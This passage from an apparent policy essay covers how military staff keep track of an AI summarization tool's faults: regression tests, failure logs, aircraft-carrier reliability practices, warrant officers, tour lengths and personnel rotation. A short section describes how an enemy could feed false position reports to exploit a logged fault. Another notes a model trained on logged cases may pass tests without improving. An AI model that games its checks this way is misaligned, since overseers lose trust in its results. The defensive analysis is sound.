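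Tests are also the best way to deal with outdated entries, because an entry expires when the tool passes its tests. Without tests, the log keeper has to guess whether an entry still holds, and people learn to ignore a log full of warnings that no longer apply. The log could hide expired entries from ordinary searches without deleting them.

Speed will matter more if Congress adopts another part of the House draft, which aims to put new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A captain rechecking the rule by hand, at one conflict every two working days, would still be checking when the next version arrived. The same part of the draft calls for a registry of each system's version history and performance, which would be a good place to publish the test results.

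Tests find only the errors somebody has already logged. A new version may fail in ways the old one didn't, so the section still needs people to report what they notice. Some outputs are also hard to grade automatically. A script can compare two locations, but it can't decide whether a summary has buried the day's most important report. And if the developer trains the model on the logged cases, it may pass those tests without handling other conflicts any better. The section should withhold some cases from the developer and vary the names and places in the rest.

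The script also needs an owner, because it may stop working when the format of the incoming reports changes, and the sergeant who wrote it may have moved by then. A broken script at least produces an error message if someone still runs it before each update, but nothing alerts a unit when the last person who knows a rule leaves.

### What an enemy could do with the log

A complete log of an AI tool's failure patterns is useful to newcomers, but the same information would be dangerous if it leaked. An enemy could use a false position report to exploit the weakness described in the captain's entry, and a full log might contain dozens of such weaknesses.

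Hiding the log from its own users may not keep a fault secret, however, because GenAI.mil runs on models from companies that also sell to the public. An enemy could find the fault by testing a public version of the same model with conflicting reports, while the planners who depend on the tool remained unaware of it. Secrecy is more useful when the fault lies in something outsiders can't reach, such as the military's own instructions to the model or the data it connects to.

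On-screen warnings reduce the risk because they show a planner one condition at a time, and only when it applies. Few people would then need the whole log, and the network could block anyone else from downloading it in bulk. Fixing a fault also makes knowledge of it mostly useless to an enemy, which is a good reason to tell the developer early.

The input and consequence fields may be the most sensitive, because they show what the staff uses the tool for and where staff acted on unchecked outputs. A planner can follow a warning without seeing either field.

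## Keeping knowledge in people who stay or move on

A unit can record what it knows about its AI tool in a log, but American aircraft carriers have kept much of their knowledge in people. Carriers land jets on a moving deck with very few serious accidents, even though almost the whole crew changes within a few years. They are the strongest counterexample to the view that turnover must make a unit unreliable. No published study appears to have tested whether staff could preserve knowledge of an AI tool this way, so the evidence comes from observers on ships, small groups in laboratories and the Army's announcements about its new specialists.

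### Flight operations in the 1980s

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise under four captains for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Nearly the entire crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. The Navy did not match people's tours to the ships' schedules, so novices replaced experienced sailors even during deployments. "As soon as you learn 90% of your job, it's time to move on," a junior officer told them.

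One of the crew's tasks was to set the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Each of its four engines must be set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 Enterprise had completed 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven such serious errors in twenty years.

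Rochlin and colleagues credit three sources of continuity:

- Many chief petty officers, the senior enlisted sailors, had served for years in one specialty and moved among similar ships.
- Many officers and some of the crew had worked on other carriers, though in different jobs.
- Replacements arrived a few at a time, so newcomers always found experienced people aboard. Only a major refit interrupted this.

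Constant training connected the three. Everyone except the most junior taught as well as learned. A newly arrived officer rarely had more than a few weeks to learn what was particular to the ship. Written procedures covered individual tasks in detail but not how to fit them together.

Crew members also checked each other's work continuously. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen to the settings for one landing, and experienced listeners reacted to any departure from the routine. Separate teams set the four engines by hand in separate compartments, so one team's slip did not spread to the others. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw something dangerous, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

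When continuity broke, the crew had to relearn a great deal. After an ordinary refit, a carrier's crew spent many weeks practicing with single aircraft before handling more. The first crew of a new carrier could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively. On another ship, the Navy cut training by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk.

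### What the observers could and couldn't show

Rochlin and colleagues chose carriers because the ships performed well, and did not compare ships with high and low turnover. Their account therefore shows that a unit can work reliably despite high turnover, but not which of its practices made that possible. They think turnover even helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and kept the crew from growing complacent. But they also saw improvements disappear before the crew could consolidate them, and carriers might have done even better with longer tours.

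The Navy also did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many errors the cross-checks caught. Even if Enterprise's records were perfect, zero losses in a million settings would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 3 in a million.

Better equipment probably explains a good part of the Navy's improvement. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy destroyed 776 of its aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Over that period the Navy adopted angled flight decks and better landing aids, and the size of its air fleet and how much it flew also changed.

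Success in one part of a ship may not extend to the rest. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered subunits such as flight operations, which were not necessarily typical of the whole organization. Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during the years when its flight deck was setting this record. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually demanding exercise had contributed.

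The carrier studies helped found research on *high-reliability organizations*, which do hazardous work with very few serious failures. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both this research and the rival theory that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. They argue that reliability differs from safety, since every part of a system can work as intended and the whole can still cause an accident. A planner who accurately copies every location from a wrong summary onto the map is reliable in this narrow sense.

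### What a planning section could copy

A carrier crew makes 600 to 1,000 arresting-gear settings on a busy day. The next landing tests each one, and a failed landing is obvious within seconds. The invented planning section reads 120 summaries a day, of which fewer than one on average is wrong, and it sees hardly any of them tested against events. A misplaced engineer company may stay on the map all day, and the section may never find out.

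The section can still easily copy constant training if it supplies the missing feedback itself. Each month it could test everyone, not only newcomers, on a few old summaries with planted errors. The members who already know about conflicting locations could take turns running the session, which would make them teachers as well as users, as on the carrier.

Cross-checks need more care, because the same missing information misleads everyone who reads the same smooth summary. If each reader noticed 30 percent of bad summaries and readers missed them independently, two readers would catch 51 percent and twelve would catch nearly 99 percent. Readers of the same summary don't miss errors independently, so adding readers helps less. The four arresting-gear teams' cross-check was worth having because they worked separately. A second planner should therefore place the unit from the original reports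 without looking at the summary.

That would take about half an hour a day if the section did it only for the six summaries a day with conflicting locations and spent five minutes on each. The section could also check ten randomly chosen ordinary summaries a week the same way to look for unknown failure patterns, but it would find a bad one only about every 20 weeks.

A separate check requires people who can still do the work by hand. Carrier crews wrote down radar data with grease pencils even though they had sophisticated electronics. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, similarly asks commanders to decide which tasks soldiers must be able to do without AI, and to train and test them on those tasks. For a planning section, those tasks should include placing units on a map from raw reports.

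Units could also adapt the sailor's duty to stop operations with little effort, by letting any planner, including the most junior, hold back an order until somebody has confirmed a doubtful location. This helps only when something looks doubtful.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies research on high-reliability organizations to AI, but does not test his argument. In his summary, such organizations treat a long run without failures as a reason to look harder, and always keep a small group of people who understand in detail what the system is doing. They even use job rotation, because people with different backgrounds interpret the same event differently. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't meet this standard, and gives the example of a police officer who gets a face-recognition alert during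 an armed confrontation. A planning section usually has time to open two reports, unlike the Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds to judge the Tornado.

Chief petty officers are the hardest part of the carrier's system to reproduce. Their knowledge stayed useful because arresting gear changes slowly, but a developer can replace a language model several times during one tour. Nobody on any staff has used GenAI.mil for more than about a year. A senior sergeant's long experience with military reports and how units move helps with every version of the tool, but the sergeant has to learn each version's faults along with everyone else.

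### Who might stay longer

*Organizing for Reliability* repeats an old story about a gun drill that included a step nobody could explain to an inspecting officer. A First World War veteran later recognized that the soldier performing the step was holding the horses, although the guns no longer had any. Similarly, someone who had been with the planning section for several versions of its tool could explain why the section checks locations and when it can stop checking them.

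Public sources don't appear to give an average time in post for any of the groups that might keep this knowledge, so the comparison has to rely on personnel rules and on what each group does.

**Warrant officers** are technical specialists who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers. They change stations like other soldiers, and the 36-month minimum does not guarantee a longer stay. But they usually remain in one field for the rest of their careers, like the chiefs who moved from ship to ship. The Army has very few warrant officers with the right background. Morris (2026), in *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*, reports that seven sergeants qualified in a new software specialty in June after 12 months of training and practical work. An official told her that a year earlier the Army had been losing sergeants with these skills to industry. Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds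 of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*, reports that ten soldiers became the first robotics technicians, another warrant officer specialty.

The Air Force has revived warrant officers for similar reasons. Its announcement, *Air Force announces selectees for first Warrant Officer Training School class*, quotes the service's top enlisted leader as saying the program preserves and enhances technical skills in cyber operations. None of these jobs mainly involves watching for errors in a staff's summaries, though a software warrant officer's might come close. One of the seven told Morris that he asks users about their problems and finds that their leaders often describe a different problem.

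In October 2025 the Army created a career field for AI officers, called 49B. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) says they will get graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reported that the first officers would change fields by October 1, 2026, and complete the transition the following year. The Army had not said how many it wanted. It's too early to know how long they will stay in a post or in uniform. They may understand better than the captain why a model drops a location from a summary, but a division with only one of them can't expect that officer to read every section's summaries.

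**Civilian employees** don't receive orders to move every few years, so a civilian in the planning section could outlast several complete sets of officers. At a fixed headquarters, civilians are the most obvious counterpart to the carrier's chiefs. They are less useful if the section deploys without them, and overseas jobs have traditionally had a five-year limit. Civilians can also leave in large numbers at once. In early 2025 the Pentagon set out to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent.

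Reservists may belong to the same unit for many years but spend little time there. The traditional commitment of one weekend a month and two weeks a year comes to about 39 days. At the planning section's error rate, a reservist who learned only from duty days would need about five years to be 95 percent sure of noticing one bad summary, and almost eleven years for three. A reservist who uses the same model every day in a civilian job would learn much faster, though perhaps about different errors.

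Some reservists have worked in the technology industry. DefenseScoop reported that in June 2025 the Army commissioned several executives from companies such as Meta and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels, whom it calls senior advisers. Three more joined their unit, Detachment 201, in June 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). They can explain how companies build and change AI systems. But an adviser who has worked for a supplier may have money or friendships tied to it, so the Army should also take advice on that supplier's faults from somebody else.

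**Vendor engineers** know the tool best and, of the groups discussed here, are the only ones who can get it fixed quickly. An engineer who supports many customers may recognize a fault in a day that would take one section months to find. How long they stay depends on the contract, which commonly runs for a year with options to extend it to five. The company can also reassign an engineer at any time. If the military changes suppliers, all the old supplier's engineers leave together.

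The company also has an interest in the tool's reputation, so even an honest engineer might describe an error as misuse, or wait for a fix instead of warning other customers. No source documents this on a military staff, but the section can guard against it with little effort by letting the engineer investigate and repair faults while a member of the section keeps the log, owns the test cases and decides when a fault is gone.

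### When everyone asks the specialist

A specialist who supports several sections can learn a tool's faults quickly. If five sections like the invented one reported every error they noticed to one specialist, the specialist would have a 95 percent chance of hearing about three errors within seven working days. A single section whose members share what they notice would need 35 working days to have the same chance.

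The drawback is that five sections would then depend on the same person. Over five years a specialist could brief about 20 newcomers to each section, none of whom would have had to work out a failure pattern themselves. When the specialist left, the sections would lose both the rules and the habit of finding new ones, even if nobody else had moved that year.

A division would be safer with two specialists who leave at least six months apart, but it may not get even one. The specialist could instead require each section to propose its own explanation of a failure before asking for help. One planner in each section could also run the tests after every update, with the specialist checking the results. Both practices take longer than asking the specialist, so a busy section will probably skip them unless its chief insists.

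### Longer tours and units that stay together

An army can also keep ordinary staff in place longer. The Army's recent cuts in moves do this to some extent, and Chipman describes several voluntary programs. One let about 6,200 soldiers stay at their duty stations in fiscal 2025. Another kept about 4,000 in place over the past year so that their children could finish high school. The Army is also offering bonuses to tank crewmen at Fort Riley and Fort Bliss who agree to stay.

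The tank program could be a useful experiment. In the older Army studies, gunners with more time in the job hit more targets, so researchers could compare gunnery scores at those two posts with scores elsewhere. They would have to account for ways that soldiers who accept a bonus may differ from those who don't. Chipman gives no results for performance.

The value of a longer tour in a planning section depends on whether people learn alone or share what they notice. The table uses the earlier estimates that a person needs about 22 months alone, or about 2 months in a section that shares, to be 95 percent sure of noticing three bad summaries.

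| Length of tour | Departures a year | Months left after learning alone | Months left after learning together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| 36 months | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| 48 months | 3 | 26 | 46 |

Adding a year to a 36-month tour nearly doubles the useful time of a planner who learns alone. But planners on 24-month tours who share what they notice get more useful time than those who learn alone on 36-month tours, and sharing costs the Army much less than changing its personnel system. These figures assume that the tool keeps the same fault throughout. If the developer replaces the model every six months, a planner working alone will probably never learn a version's faults in time, however long the tour.

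The Army has tried several times to go further and keep whole units together. In 1955 it began exchanging entire divisions, including families, between the United States and Germany, but it stopped by the end of the decade. In 1981 it started COHORT, which kept soldiers who had trained together as recruits in the same company for about three years. Evaluators from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research found strong bonds among the soldiers but weaker ones between soldiers and leaders, and the Army dropped the program in the 1990s. The 2004 plan for three-year combat units later competed with the deployment schedules for Iraq and Afghanistan.

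These programs aimed mainly at cohesion and morale, so their results are weak evidence about knowledge of equipment, let alone of AI tools. They do show that such a policy is hard to sustain, because even a stable unit loses people to injury, resignation and family emergencies. A section of twelve that lost 10 percent of its members a year would have about nine left after three years unless it accepted replacements, in which case it would no longer be a closed unit.

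Stability has other drawbacks. A captain who stays in the planning section for four years may miss the command job needed for promotion, and a sergeant may have to postpone a course. If every unit spent six months of each three-year cycle rebuilding, one in six would be unready at any time. The Army would also have to leave posts elsewhere empty, because it can't send a stabilized planner to fill them. When the three years end, it would have to replace the section's members as a block.

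Staggering moves avoids the sudden loss with less disruption. The planning section can do this without keeping all twelve people, as long as the captain, the major and the sergeant don't all leave in the same summer and each overlaps with a successor. Delaying one move by three months might be enough. The section's chief would have to ask the personnel office to arrange this, because its records don't show who knows about the locations.

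### Carrying a rule to another unit

If the captain moves to a division that uses the same version of the tool, the Army keeps the captain's knowledge and may be able to use it there. Rochlin and colleagues saw this on aircraft carriers, where sailors spread new methods and lessons around the fleet, often as sea stories. The specialists who run launches and landings had formed an association that met every year to exchange information.

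A group does not always accept what a newcomer knows. Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation*, tested this with small groups that made paper sailboats. They moved a member from one group to another, and the newcomer brought a routine that was better or worse than the group's own. Some groups shared a larger identity with the newcomer, as members of two teams in the same company might, and others did not.

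Groups that shared an identity with the newcomer were more likely to adopt the newcomer's routine when it was better than their own than when it was worse. Groups that didn't share an identity mostly kept their own routine, even when the new one would have made them more productive. A shared identity seems to have led people to judge the routine on its merits, when they might otherwise have dismissed it because of who brought it.

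Aimée Kane's later experiment, *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (2010), found that shared identity mattered especially when the merits of a routine were hard to see. The merits of the captain's rule are hard to see because nine checks out of ten find nothing wrong, and a new section could easily conclude that the captain is wasting everyone's time. The captain should therefore bring an unclassified copy of a bad summary with its source reports, or run a pair of conflicting reports through the tool until it fails in front of the new colleagues.

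A soldier who moves between divisions stays in the Army, which should help, but a unit proud of its own methods may still treat a newcomer as an outsider. Many units arriving in Afghanistan ignored their predecessors' advice for that reason. Bunderson, Van der Vegt and Sparrowe (2014), in *Status Inertia and Member Replacement in Role-Differentiated Teams*, argue that a replacement can prompt a group to learn only if the group grants that person status. One of the Army's new software warrant officers told Morris that his duties would probably stay the same after his promotion, but that leaders would take what he says more seriously.

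Rotation also spreads a rule more slowly than a shared log, which could reach fifty sections the same day. Suppose all twelve members of a section know the rule and four leave each year. If two of the four join sections that use the same tool, and one of those two persuades the new colleagues, the rule reaches one more section in the first year. If every section that adopts the rule passes it on at the same rate, eight sections will know it after three years and fifty after nearly six, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times.

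People can pass on skills that a log can't record. The sergeant can show a new section how to tell when a unit has stood still too long for its task, and that skill will outlast any version of the tool. The captain's habit of comparing the times on two reports may also remain useful after the original fault is gone.

People also carry false rules to their next unit. The major may tell the next unit never to use the tool for anything involving bridges, and that ban will spread more easily than a sergeant's better-founded suspicion because of the major's rank. The new section should ask both of them what they saw, when, and in which version of the tool, and then test it on a few bridge summaries of its own.
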